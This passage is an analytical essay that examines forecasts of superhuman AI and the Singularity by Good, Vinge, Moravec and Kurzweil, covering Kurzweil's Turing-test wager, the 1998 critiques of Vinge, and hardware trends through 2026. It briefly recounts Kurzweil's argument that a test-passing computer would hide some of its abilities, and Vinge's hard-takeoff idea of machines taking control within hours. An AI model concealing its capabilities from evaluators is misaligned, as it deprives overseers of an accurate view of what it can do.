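Kurzweil thought the expansion in the early 2030s would not be profound enough to count as the Singularity, but that the one in the mid-2040s would. AI Impacts asks why the threshold should be a billion, and why matching all of humanity every year would not already transform the world. The calculation doesn't resolve this, because it only estimates when a given amount of computing will exist, and Kurzweil chose the amount that would count as the Singularity.

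The calculation also requires computing to get cheaper much faster than before. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes 30 doublings, and fitting them between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s means one every five or six months. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil gives a doubling time of about sixteen months. At that rate, they would take 40 years and end in the 2070s.

The 2024 book describes an expansion that fits his measured rate better. Kurzweil expects people to connect their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, when the artificial part of their minds will provide thousands of times more capacity than the biological part. By 2045, he expects a many-millionfold increase. Going from a thousandfold to a millionfold takes ten doublings, or about thirteen years at sixteen months each. He kept the 2045 date, but his forecast now requires much less growth after the early 2030s.

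In both versions, superhuman AI can come long before the Singularity. Kurzweil argues that a computer will have to hide some of its abilities to pass the Turing test, since solving any maths problem instantly would give it away. He therefore expects AI at that level to be far better than the best humans in most fields. If he is right, the computer that passes in 2029 would probably meet Vinge's definition of superhuman intelligence.

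The year 2029 matches Vinge's event far better than 2045 does, but still imperfectly. A computer might imitate a person well without being more intelligent than one. Kurzweil also told his readers in 2024 that they were probably closer in time to the first superhuman AI than to his 2012 book, and that statement allows for a date as late as about 2036. If someone builds a superhuman machine in 2029 and people merge with its successors in 2045, both Vinge and Kurzweil will have been right.

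Vinge imagined the world transformed within months or even days of the first superhuman intelligence, while Kurzweil leaves sixteen years between the Turing test and the Singularity and expects people to enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt. Vinge also thought joining people to computers was probably easier than building a separate mind, whereas Kurzweil's timetable puts the separate mind first.

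### The wager with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. It was the first wager on Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's site for long-term predictions. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) set the stakes at $20,000 in *Bet 1*. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

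Kurzweil (2002) explains the rules in *A wager on the Turing test*. A three-member committee chooses three judges and three human participants whom the judges do not know. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their representatives, sit on the committee and choose its third member. Each judge exchanges text messages for two hours with each of the three people and the computer, for a total of 24 hours. The participants may lie about themselves.

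The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- The judges rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as those of two of the three people.

The ranking condition is so strict that a computer the judges could not tell from the people would meet it only half the time, or somewhat more often because ties count in its favour. It would be equally likely to finish in any of the four places, and it must finish in the top two. A session consists of at least three such trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass.

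The two-hour interviews address a weakness Kurzweil pointed out in 1990, when he wrote that computers were already close to fooling naive judges in short conversations. The committee could still choose naive judges, since the rules do not require expertise. Judges and human participants may not use machine intelligence to enhance their own, so a judge cannot ask an AI system for help spotting the computer.

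Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the Turing test before the end of 2029. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 524 forecasters answering the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put the chance at 85 per cent. A separate group of 174 gave April 2029 as their median date for passing a long, informed and adversarial Turing test. Unless they were very sure of that date, this implies a chance of not much more than half by the end of 2029. The odds seem to depend heavily on who is forecasting and how hard they expect the test to be.

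### The four forecasters compared

The table gives each forecast its own row, because Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each made more than one.

| Forecaster | Event | Year or range | Stated confidence | Grounds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1978 | "For what it is worth" | Expected growth in AI research, without a calculation | Failed |
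| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By the end of the twentieth century | "More probable than not" | Mainly his own opinion, with estimates of size and cost | Failed |
| Moravec, 1998 | Home computers match the brain's power | Before 2030 | No probability | The retina comparison and falling computer prices | Three years left |
| Moravec, 1999 | Machines match humans, then surpass them | 2040, then 2050 | No probability | Hardware growth and step-by-step robot development | Not yet due |
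| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence by any of four routes | 2005–2030 | "Surprised" if outside the range | Mainly the hardware trend | Did not come too early; about four years left |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | A computer passes the Turing test beyond reasonable dispute | 2020–2070 | "No assurance" of accuracy | Judgement about the abilities it would need | Range still open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 onwards | A computer passes the Turing test | By 2029 | No probability, but a $20,000 wager | Hardware growth and brain research | Three years left |
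| Kurzweil, 2005 onwards | People merge with AI and vastly expand their intelligence | Around 2045 | Trends "suggest" it | Growth in computing power for a given price | Not yet due |

The forecasts by Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil are not independent. Vinge cited Moravec's work on hardware, and Kurzweil thanked Moravec as an expert reader of his 2005 book. All three forecasts relied on computers continuing to get cheaper, so all of their dates would have been in doubt if that trend had stopped early.

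### What each forecast risked

Good named a single year, 1978, which could easily be wrong, but he attached almost no confidence to it. He also risked little by writing "more probable than not", which commits a forecaster only to slightly better than even odds, so he would have earned little credit for being right.

Vinge's forecast would have been wrong if superhuman intelligence had arrived before 2005, as Good's forecast for the twentieth century implied. The greater risk is that it won't arrive by the end of 2030, since it might take centuries or never arrive. Vinge's range covers 26 years and allows four routes, so a success would not show that he had judged either the year or the method precisely.

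Kurzweil's 2029 date is a deadline that a computer passing in 2015 would also have met, so he can only be wrong by being too optimistic. He still risked more than he did in 1990, because if a computer first passes in 2035, his 1990 range will be correct but he will lose the wager. The written rules and independently held stakes also make a failure harder for him to explain away than for Vinge, who never defined a test.

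Kurzweil gave a single approximate year, 2045, for an event that has no agreed threshold. Observers can check how much computing $1,000 buys, but they could argue for years about whether human intelligence has expanded enough to qualify. Moravec also gave dates for lizardlike robots and affordable hardware, so readers could begin to judge his forecast decades before 2050.

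## Objections to the forecast and Vinge's defence of it, 1998 to 2010

Vinge repeated his dates several times between 1998 and 2010 without changing them. His answers to critics during those years show how confident he was and what he thought might prove him wrong.

The economist Robin Hanson gathered the most detailed criticism in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998). He invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Good and Moravec were invited but did not comment. An open debate followed from 6 to 20 September 1998 on the email list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technological change.

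The commenters mostly disputed what would happen after someone made a machine equal to a human mind. Vinge wrote that people in his earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could make one.

### Which claim has a date

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that authors used "the singularity" for at least three separate things: extremely fast technological progress (Verticality), the creation of minds more intelligent than humans (Superintelligence), and the impossibility of knowing today what the world will be like afterwards (Unpredictability). He asked whether a Singularity would have happened if superintelligence arrived and progress became extremely fast, but the results were predictable.

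Vinge replied that he considered extremely fast progress "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. In a message to the email list, he reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result if technical progress continued for "another few years", and that progress after that would be harder to understand than past advances.

Vinge's forecast requires only that superhuman intelligence arrive between 2005 and 2030. An objection counts against that date only if it gives a reason for superhuman intelligence to take longer or never arrive. Objections to runaway progress or unpredictability count against what he expected to happen after it arrived.

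### Objections to the date

Most of the commenters expected superhuman minds eventually, or accepted them for the sake of argument, but few said when. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI, was the only one to endorse Vinge's range, which he called "exactly my own guess". The Australian writer Damien Broderick said a number of scientists put the date at 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020. Hanson expected that sped-up computer copies of human minds would probably begin to appear within the next century, which allows for dates decades after Vinge's limit of 2030.

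Alexander Chislenko, a writer on AI and the future, made the most direct objection to the hardware argument. If programmers can model a small insect's intelligence today, he wrote, a million times more memory and speed will only give them "a lot of very fast insects". Anything better would require new design methods, which would have to come from either slow humans or automatic evolution. This is close to John McCarthy's view that AI needed breakthroughs more than faster computers.

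Chislenko also thought people always pay most attention to whichever trend is about to peak. They had extrapolated population growth and then energy use, and both had slowed down. They next extrapolated expansion into space, but turned to computer memory and speed before that expansion had time to slow. Vinge agreed that people do this but thought computing was a special case, because powerful computers could plausibly be connected to superhuman intelligence. That is a good reason to watch hardware, but it doesn't show that the trend will last long enough to produce such intelligence.

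The Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg described how the trend might change direction. If chipmakers expected to need components a few billionths of a metre across by 2020 but could not make them until 2030, the industry might meanwhile lower its expectations, write more efficient software or link many processors together. By 2030, computing might have developed so differently that the original projection no longer applied. A ten-year delay would also use up much of Vinge's 26-year range.

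Vinge supplied what he later called the strongest argument against the Singularity. He named it "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. According to Murphy's Counterpoint, the effectiveness of the best possible software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. For example, if a computer goes from a million operations per second to a trillion, the best software for it becomes only twice as effective. Vinge said he wasn't claiming this was true, and admitted he had given no way to measure a program's effectiveness.

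Vinge suggested a way to tell which future was coming. If programmers continued to specify exactly what large systems do, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology, he thought the Singularity was likely, and that within ten or fifteen years animals might be the best comparison for the most powerful systems. Since about 2020, developers of the leading AI systems have trained neural networks instead of writing out each behaviour, which is much closer to the biological approach.

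On 15 September 1998, Vinge ranked the possible outcomes by likelihood, while calling it "really foolish" to bet on them:

1. Superhuman intelligence emerges very abruptly from fine-grained distributed systems, meaning huge numbers of small networked devices.
2. There is no Singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software.
3. Intelligence amplification produces it, or humanity and its technology gradually become a single compound being. He considered these two equally likely.

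The ranking has no percentages, so an outcome in second place could have a probability of 5 per cent or 45 per cent. This makes the word "surprised" in his forecast harder to interpret. If Vinge thought the chance of no Singularity was anywhere near 45 per cent, he should not have expected to be very surprised if 2031 arrived without one.

### Whether progress would run away

Hanson's main objection was that smarter designers need not produce faster progress. He described how some people imagine a runaway in which an engineer repeatedly makes itself 1 per cent smarter, each time more quickly, because the task stays equally hard while the engineer improves.

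A simple calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose the first improvement takes a year, and each 1 per cent gain in intelligence lets the engineer do the same work 1 per cent faster. Infinitely many improvements then take a total of 101 years, after which the engineer is infinitely intelligent. But if each improvement is also 1 per cent harder than the last, every one takes a year and there is no explosion. If each is 2 per cent harder, each takes longer than the last.

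Hanson thought improvements would get harder because people make the easy ones first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores had risen steadily over the century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers far more capable for decades, yet Moore's Law had not sped up, because chips had also become harder to design.

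The last example is the most relevant because it concerns the technology behind Vinge's dates. It shows that just keeping the same pace can require better tools. But human engineers, whose brains didn't get any faster, still did much of the work, so the example can't show what would happen if machines did all of it.

Vinge defended his prediction of fast progress by repeating his 1993 argument that minds able to test ideas faster make faster progress. In a message titled *Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson pointed out that growth had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of human brains, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on the rate of progress.

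The programmer Hal Finney suggested that computers might still have been too small a part of the world's total thinking power to matter, but he expected them to provide most of it within a few decades. Hanson replied that even if growth then depended on total computing power, the economy might double only every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. It would still be a drastic change, since an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double.

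In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson extrapolated the history of economic growth and found that the world economy might switch to a much faster mode in about a century and a half, around 2150. A new technology could bring this forward, but only if it were useful almost everywhere in the economy. His date is more than a century later than Vinge's, but it is for faster economic growth, and superhuman intelligence could appear by 2030 without immediately causing such growth.

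Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, thought superhuman intelligence would bring "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even very fast minds would have to run experiments and wait for the results. They would also need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity clearly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He expected superhuman minds to work within the economy and speed it up gradually.

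More had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive at some point, and he thought speeding it up would probably lead easily to weak superhumanity. He doubted only that a higher kind of mind would follow quickly, which he thought might take years, decades or centuries. Weak superhumanity is enough for Vinge's dated forecast, so Vinge could still be right about 2030 even if More was completely right about the surge.

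Hanson was disappointed with Vinge's defence. He concluded that Vinge used "singularity" to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and that Vinge was unwilling to defend his "dramatic opinions" about timing. This is largely fair on the speed of change, because Vinge offered little beyond analogies. In 1993 Vinge had given a hardware-based argument for the date, but he did not develop it in the discussion.

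### Control and understanding

The physicist Michael Nielsen disputed that the human era would end. He argued that it would end only if superhuman machines dominated everything that matters to people, and that they might want other things. Humans and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly don't compete for the same things. Vinge accepted that humans and superhuman minds might be able to live in the same area, but added that some less capable superhuman minds might still compete with people.

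Sandberg doubted that one group could get far ahead of everyone else. Advanced projects need specialists from many fields, and useful technology tends to spread through trade and publication. The United States had nuclear weapons first but could not stop other countries from developing them.

Several commenters objected to Vinge's claim that the world after the Singularity would be "unknowable". Hanson argued that goldfish can't understand people because goldfish can't think abstractly. He thought that humans, who can, could probably understand much about a smarter mind if someone explained it to them. Nielsen noted that the laws of physics would limit even a superhuman machine, which probably could not send signals faster than light. Bostrom thought that people could predict some of such a machine's behaviour from its values, which its makers could choose.

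Vinge partly conceded the point. He still leaned towards the stronger claim, but said a more "level-headed view" had become more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He described a creature whose conscious thinking was not much deeper than a person's, but whose intuition drew on vast amounts of information. None of this affects the 2005–2030 range, because a superhuman mind could appear in that period whether or not people understand it.

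### The lower bound passes

Superhuman intelligence had not arrived by the start of 2005, so Vinge was right that it would not come earlier. He deserves little credit for this, because very few people expected it by then. Yudkowsky's T-shirts in 1998 had "Singularity 2005" on them, but he called this a target and not a prediction.

The absence of superhuman intelligence before 2005 counts slightly in favour of people who thought it would never happen. If Vinge gave it a 5 per cent chance of arriving by then, he was 95 per cent sure of the actual outcome, while a sceptic who gave it no chance was certain. Vinge did better than Good, whose forecast for the twentieth century had failed.

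### Restatements from 2003 to 2007

In comments he added to his essay in 2003, Vinge wrote that he still found the range "reasonable". He also said the original had missed the strongest argument against the Singularity, the failure to manage software complexity. In 1993 he had mainly worried that the brain might be too powerful or too unlike a computer to match. Now he thought people might build powerful enough hardware but be unable to organise it into a superhuman mind. He recommended watching large software projects and attempts to apply biological methods to networks of computers.

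The 2003 comments also distinguish a hard takeoff, in which superhuman minds take control within a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff that lasts decades or perhaps more than a century. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge added that people might disagree about when a soft takeoff began or ended. That would make his forecast difficult to judge. If machines slowly overtake people between 2025 and 2060, one observer could date the event to 2029, within the forecast range, and another to 2045.

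In the same talk, he called the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon", though not at all a sure thing. He had not made this exception for catastrophes when he gave his dates in 1993. He had long taken such dangers seriously, however, and in 1998 had called self-destruction "quite a plausible scenario".

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk at the Long Now Foundation, Vinge (2007) described in more detail how he might turn out to be wrong. According to Stewart Brand's summary, *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Vinge began by saying he still thought a Singularity in the next few decades was the most likely outcome.

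Vinge imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which people never work out how to write the software. The signs would appear in roughly this order:

1. Programmers keep using ordinary software engineering, and projects meant to exploit faster hardware fail more and more spectacularly.
2. Some projects fail so badly that their owners have to abandon them. Large, fully automatic systems also fail.
3. Customers stop wanting more advanced hardware because nobody can use it properly, and manufacturers slow down their improvements.
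4. Moore's Law fails, even if chips have not reached a physical limit. Research that depends on better computers then stagnates.

By 2040, elderly enthusiasts would be wandering around retirement homes asking where the Singularity was.

He then described three possible futures for humanity. In "A Return to MADness", countries again threaten one another with nuclear destruction. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side dares attack because both would be destroyed. In "The Golden Age", population declines peacefully and everyone eventually has a high standard of living. In "The Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly destroy or damage civilisation, which then recovers. Vinge thought the cycle of disasters was much more plausible than the golden age, and he urged people to build self-sufficient settlements in space.

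These futures don't help to date the Singularity, but the signs of failure make the forecast easier to test. If software projects had kept failing and demand for hardware had collapsed by 2020, Vinge would have had good reason to give up his dates ten years before 2030. The absence of these signs is weaker evidence for the forecast, because software and hardware can keep improving for decades without producing a superhuman mind.

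### The 2008 critics

In June 2008, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special issue on the Singularity. Its introduction, in *IEEE Special Report The Singularity* (2008), mentions the nickname "the rapture of the geeks". In his essay for the issue, *Signs of the Singularity*, Vinge stood by 2030 as the latest date for his forecast, provided that the world avoided a major catastrophe.

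Vinge also defended the possibility of a hard takeoff, repeating his comparison with the rise of humans. In an extract printed by Gizmodo, he cited how fast malicious software such as the Slammer worm had spread across the Internet. The worm shows that a program can copy itself very quickly, but it spread on existing computers and did not become more intelligent.

In the same issue, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that technological progress was not accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and computers. Child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 per cent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less progress, mostly in information technology.

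Nordmann's objection reasonably challenges the idea that all technology is speeding up, but Vinge's dates don't depend on that idea. They depend mainly on computer hardware, and Nordmann accepted that computing power had doubled every 18 to 24 months. Progress in medicine or transport could stay slow right up to the year someone builds a superhuman machine.

Nordmann's criticism of extrapolation is more relevant to the date. He argued that Moore's Law had held partly because the chip industry adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to keep up with it. Nobody in the industry denied that it would eventually meet physical limits, yet believers in the Singularity extended it indefinitely. Vinge needed hardware progress to last only until superhuman intelligence arrived, so a limit reached in 2010 might have affected his forecast, but one reached in 2040 would not.

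Nordmann also criticized predictions about intelligence amplification. In 2002, people could send two bits per minute from their brains to a computer, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. But users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, and Nordmann thought removing the need for this effort would require a much better understanding of how the brain produces thoughts. This counts against Vinge's view that joining people to computers would be easier than building a separate mind, but not against the other routes to superhuman intelligence.

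### The 2010 restatement

By July 2010, friends were asking Vinge whether the Singularity was on schedule. Vinge (2010) told an AI conference that he still considered a Singularity between 2005 and 2030 the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. He also thought hardware was on track.

It was reasonable for Vinge to keep his dates, because only about a fifth of the period from 2005 to 2030 had passed by mid-2010. Suppose that in 1993 he gave superhuman intelligence a 5 per cent chance of arriving before 2005 and a 90 per cent chance of arriving in that period, spread evenly over the years. When it had not arrived by mid-2010, his probability that it would arrive by the end of 2030 should have fallen only from 95 to about 93 per cent. If he had instead given the period a 65 per cent chance, his probability should have fallen from 70 to about 63 per cent.

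Vinge's list of routes had changed since 1993. It now included "Digital Gaia", a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors, which he called a "clearcut, credible path". He had ranked this fine-grained route first in 1998. Biology was no longer a separate route. In the 2005 talk, he had put it under intelligence amplification, and by 2010 he thought biological life had no long-term future as a route to superhuman intelligence.

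Vinge also lists later talks on related subjects, including *Group Minds* in 2012 and a second talk called *Species of Mind* in 2013.

### Whether the forecast became harder to refute

The catastrophe exception protects Vinge only if a catastrophe happens before the end of 2030. A nuclear war that destroyed the computer industry would make his 1993 forecast wrong but would not count against the 2008 version. Vinge never said how bad a catastrophe had to be, so someone could try to use a smaller disaster as an excuse. The COVID-19 pandemic would be a poor excuse, since it killed millions of people but didn't stop the development of computers or AI.

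The phrase "most likely non-catastrophic outcome" weakens the forecast more. The most likely of four possible outcomes could have a probability of only 30 per cent, and nobody should be surprised when it doesn't happen. But Vinge also stood by his original dates in 2008 and 2010, so it is fairer to hold him to the stronger claim that he would be surprised if the event came after 2030.

The forecast could also come true through Digital Gaia, but this would be particularly hard to check because it is unclear how anyone would test billions of scattered devices for superhuman intelligence. In 1998, Vinge suggested that people might mistake a superhuman mind for a force of nature. But he also grouped a Singularity that nobody can recognise with one that doesn't happen. By that standard, nobody could defend the forecast in 2031 by claiming that the Singularity had happened unnoticed.

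Vinge also changed his definition of the event, which made the forecast harder to fulfil. In the 1993 essay, weak superhumanity would have been enough, but in 2007 and 2010 he defined the event as the creation of beings "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". A machine that was far better than people at science but worse at writing novels would not meet that definition.

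## Computer hardware measured against the forecast

Vinge based his dates "largely" on the steady improvement of computer hardware, so the hardware record is the most direct test of his reasoning. Hardware kept improving after 1993, but from about 2004 individual processors almost stopped getting faster, and computing power grew mainly because engineers used more processors at once.

### The levelling-off sign

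Vinge expected that if his forecast was wrong, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate chip design. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Design* (2001), part of the chip industry's shared forecast, called the cost of design "the greatest threat" to further progress. The number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) on a chip was growing faster than engineers' ability to use them well. Microprocessor design teams had twice as many people checking the design as creating it.

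But design tools had improved greatly since 1993, the year of Vinge's essay. ITRS estimated that a chip for a handheld organiser cost about $15 million to design in 2001, and would have cost $342 million without those improvements. *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2003 Edition Design* (2003) put the figures at $20 million and $630 million. Better tools had thus cut the cost by a factor of about 23 by 2001 and 31 by 2003. These figures come from a cost model, and nobody actually designed a chip without the improved tools. Still, they suggest that automation was keeping up reasonably well in the years when Vinge's sign required it to fall behind.

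### Why processors stopped getting faster

*The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, estimates that the performance of a single processor grew about a hundredfold per decade until around 2004, and about twofold per decade after that. The earlier rate is one doubling every 18 months, the same rate Moravec had assumed in 1988. The committee measured performance by clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second.

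The cause was heat. For decades, chipmakers had benefited from a pattern called Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. When they made transistors smaller, they could also lower the voltage, so a given area of chip used about the same power even though it held more transistors and ran faster.

A chip's power consumption depends on the number of transistors, the electrical charge each must move, the clock speed and the square of the voltage. Suppose engineers make every transistor 30 per cent shorter and narrower:

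- About twice as many transistors fit in the same area.
- Each can switch about 40 per cent faster.
- Each has about 30 per cent less capacitance, so it moves less charge at a given voltage.
- If the voltage also falls by 30 per cent, its square falls by about half, and the chip's total power stays roughly the same.

If the voltage stays where it was, the same step nearly doubles the chip's power. Five such steps would multiply it by about 30.

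By the early 2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. A transistor switches off below a certain threshold voltage, and if that threshold is too low, current leaks through even when the transistor is off. Processors had also reached about 100 watts, which Horowitz (2014) gives as the limit for cheap, quiet air cooling in an office. Manufacturers responded by holding down clock speeds and putting several processors, or cores, on each chip.

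This only partly matches Vinge's sign. A major hardware curve levelled off close to the time he gave, but the number of transistors per chip and total computing power kept growing. The main cause was also physical, because transistors leaked and automated design tools could not prevent it. Design played some part, since the committee found that engineers had little left to gain by improving the internal structure of a single processor, but that is different from being unable to automate the work.

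The committee worried mainly about software. Parallel chips help only if programmers can divide a task among many cores, and there was no good general method for doing that. The committee warned that without one, growth in computing performance would end. This resembles Vinge's "Age of Failed Dreams", in which nobody can write the software.

Neural networks suit parallel chips unusually well. Running them mostly involves multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and thousands of small processors can do many of those calculations at once. AI developers therefore did not have to wait for a general solution to parallel programming.

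In *Talk for USENIX'05*, Vinge had already described a future in which some hardware trends levelled off while others continued. He expected progress to continue in "simple, large structures", such as memory and signal-processing circuits. Chips with thousands of similar processing units fit that description fairly well. But he was describing a world without a Singularity, so the match doesn't support his forecast.

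### Supercomputers, AI chips and $1,000 of computing

Engineers measure computing speed in FLOP per second, where one FLOP is an arithmetic operation on a number with a decimal point. IBM's Roadrunner became the first petaflop supercomputer in 2008, performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, became the first officially ranked exaflop machine in 2022, performing 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. That thousandfold increase in 14 years is one doubling about every 17 months, so the fastest supercomputers kept up Moravec's 1988 pace long after the speed of single processors had stalled.

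A current AI chip is faster than all of Roadrunner, at least for the arithmetic used in AI. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) describes Lux, a US government machine with just over 4,000 of AMD's MI355X chips. Lux peaks at 20 exaflops, or about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip, with 8-bit numbers, which are imprecise but often good enough for neural networks. With the 64-bit numbers used to rank supercomputers, it reaches only 317 petaflops, or about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per second per chip.

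The price of computing is harder to establish. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, puts the price of an Nvidia V100, an AI chip that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at about $10,000. At that price, $1,000 bought about 10¹³ FLOP per second in 2020. If computing power for a given price has since doubled every two years, $1,000 buys about 8 × 10¹³ in 2026. If it has doubled every 16 months, the rate Kurzweil gave in 2024, $1,000 buys about 2 × 10¹⁴. A rough estimate is 10¹⁴, but this treats $1,000 as buying a fraction of a chip and leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer. Recent shortages may also have raised prices.

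The table compares these speeds with estimates of the brain's computing speed that Moravec published in 1998 (10¹⁴ operations per second) and Kurzweil in 1999 (2 × 10¹⁶). It counts each operation as one FLOP, which is only approximately right.

| Hardware | FLOP per second | In Moravec's brains | In Kurzweil's brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| First petaflop supercomputer, 2008 | 10¹⁵ | 10 | One-twentieth |
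| First exaflop supercomputer, 2022 | 10¹⁸ | 10,000 | 50 |
| One MI355X chip, 2026, with 8-bit numbers | About 5 × 10¹⁵ | 50 | One-quarter |
| $1,000 of AI chip, 2026 | Roughly 10¹⁴ | About 1 | About one two-hundredth |

Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up well. He expected the largest supercomputers to be more than powerful enough to match the human brain by about 2008, and Roadrunner had ten times the power he thought necessary. He also expected home computers to reach 10¹⁴ operations per second before 2030. $1,000 already seems to buy about that much AI arithmetic, though an ordinary processor running ordinary programs would be far slower.

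Kurzweil was much too optimistic about price. He expected a $4,000 computer to perform 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2019, but in 2020 $4,000 bought about 4 × 10¹³ on a V100, 500 times less. In his 2005 book, he predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ by the early 2030s. It buys 10¹⁴ in 2026, so meeting that prediction would take another thousandfold improvement in roughly six years, or one doubling about every seven months.

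Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, wrote that the world was "into petaflops computing" and still seemed to be on track with the hardware side of Moravec's picture. He was right about supercomputers, but the National Research Council's committee calculated that single-processor performance in 2010 was already about a tenth of what the old trend would have given. His judgement therefore depended on counting the full combined performance of parallel machines, which was reasonable for a comparison with the brain, since the brain also does many things at once.

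### Why the supercomputer ranking now misleads

The fastest supercomputers have improved more slowly since 2022. According to TOP500 (2026), the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, China's LineShine took first place in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflops, about double the speed of the first exaflop machine four years earlier.

The next list, in November 2026, looked even more like a plateau. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that the top ten had not changed and that only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993. The combined speed of all 500 had risen by 4.4 per cent in six months, to 19.57 exaflops. At that rate, it would take about eight years to double.

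Chips were going to AI data centres outside this ranking, so the ranking alone does not show that Vinge's levelling-off had arrived twenty years late. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. The largest known AI data centres together had computing power equivalent to 15.8 million H100s, an Nvidia AI chip from 2022. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so the total is about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP per second.

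That is about 800 times the combined speed of the 500 ranked supercomputers, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the ranking uses 64-bit numbers. Lux is about 63 times slower with 64-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones. If the data centres slowed by the same factor, they would still have about 13 times the ranked total. Slow growth in the ranking in 2026 therefore mostly reflects who is buying chips.

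### How much computing the brain needs

Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts about the computing power that would be enough to match the brain. He considered four methods:

- **Mechanism:** estimate the computing needed to model what neurons do, in enough detail to perform the same tasks.
- **Function:** find a part of the brain whose job computers can already do approximately, and scale up. Moravec did this with the retina.
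- **Physical limits:** use the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information to set an upper bound.
- **Communication:** use the amount of information that moves around the brain as evidence of how much it computes.

He relied most on the first. Roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals pass through the brain's synapses each second, and he allowed between one and 100 FLOP for each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match the brain's abilities, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10 per cent.

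Carlsmith gave less weight to Moravec's method, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. Moravec's 10¹⁴ still falls well inside Carlsmith's range, as does Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶, but the range spans a factor of 10,000, so this agreement gives the estimates only limited support. Carlsmith also warned that he was not a neuroscientist, that neuroscientists had reached no consensus, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low figures.

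As a worked example, the table uses the low, middle and high figures from his estimated range, plus 10²¹ as an extreme case.

| Brain figure, in FLOP per second | When a supercomputer reached it | When a single AI chip reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low) | Early 2000s | By 2020; the V100 performs about 10¹⁴ |
| 10¹⁵ (middle) | 2008, with Roadrunner | About 2022, with the H100 |
| 10¹⁷ (high) | By 2020; Japan's Fugaku performs about 4 × 10¹⁷ | Not yet; the MI355X is about 20 times too slow |
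| 10²¹ (extreme) | Not yet; LineShine is about 450 times too slow | Not yet |

By the middle figure, hardware reached parity with the brain in 2008, early in the 2002 to 2032 period that most participants in the 1992 workshop expected. Even the high figure was achievable by 2020. A minority at the workshop suspected that the brain was ten billion times more powerful than the computers of 1992. Carlsmith's estimate makes that look unlikely, though it has not been disproved.

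FLOP per second also doesn't measure how quickly a computer can move data. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* instead uses traversed edges per second, or how fast a machine can follow links in a large network of data. By this measure, the brain was roughly one to thirty times as powerful as IBM's Sequoia, then the best supercomputer on that test. Sequoia could perform more than 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, already well past Carlsmith's middle figure for arithmetic. Computers may therefore have matched the brain at moving data several years after they matched it at arithmetic.

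In 2008, no AI system resembled general intelligence, and large language models did not become the leading AI systems until about 2020. Vinge had expected such a delay, so it doesn't count against him, but it shows that the date of hardware parity is a poor guide to when intelligence will arrive.

### Why training computation became more important

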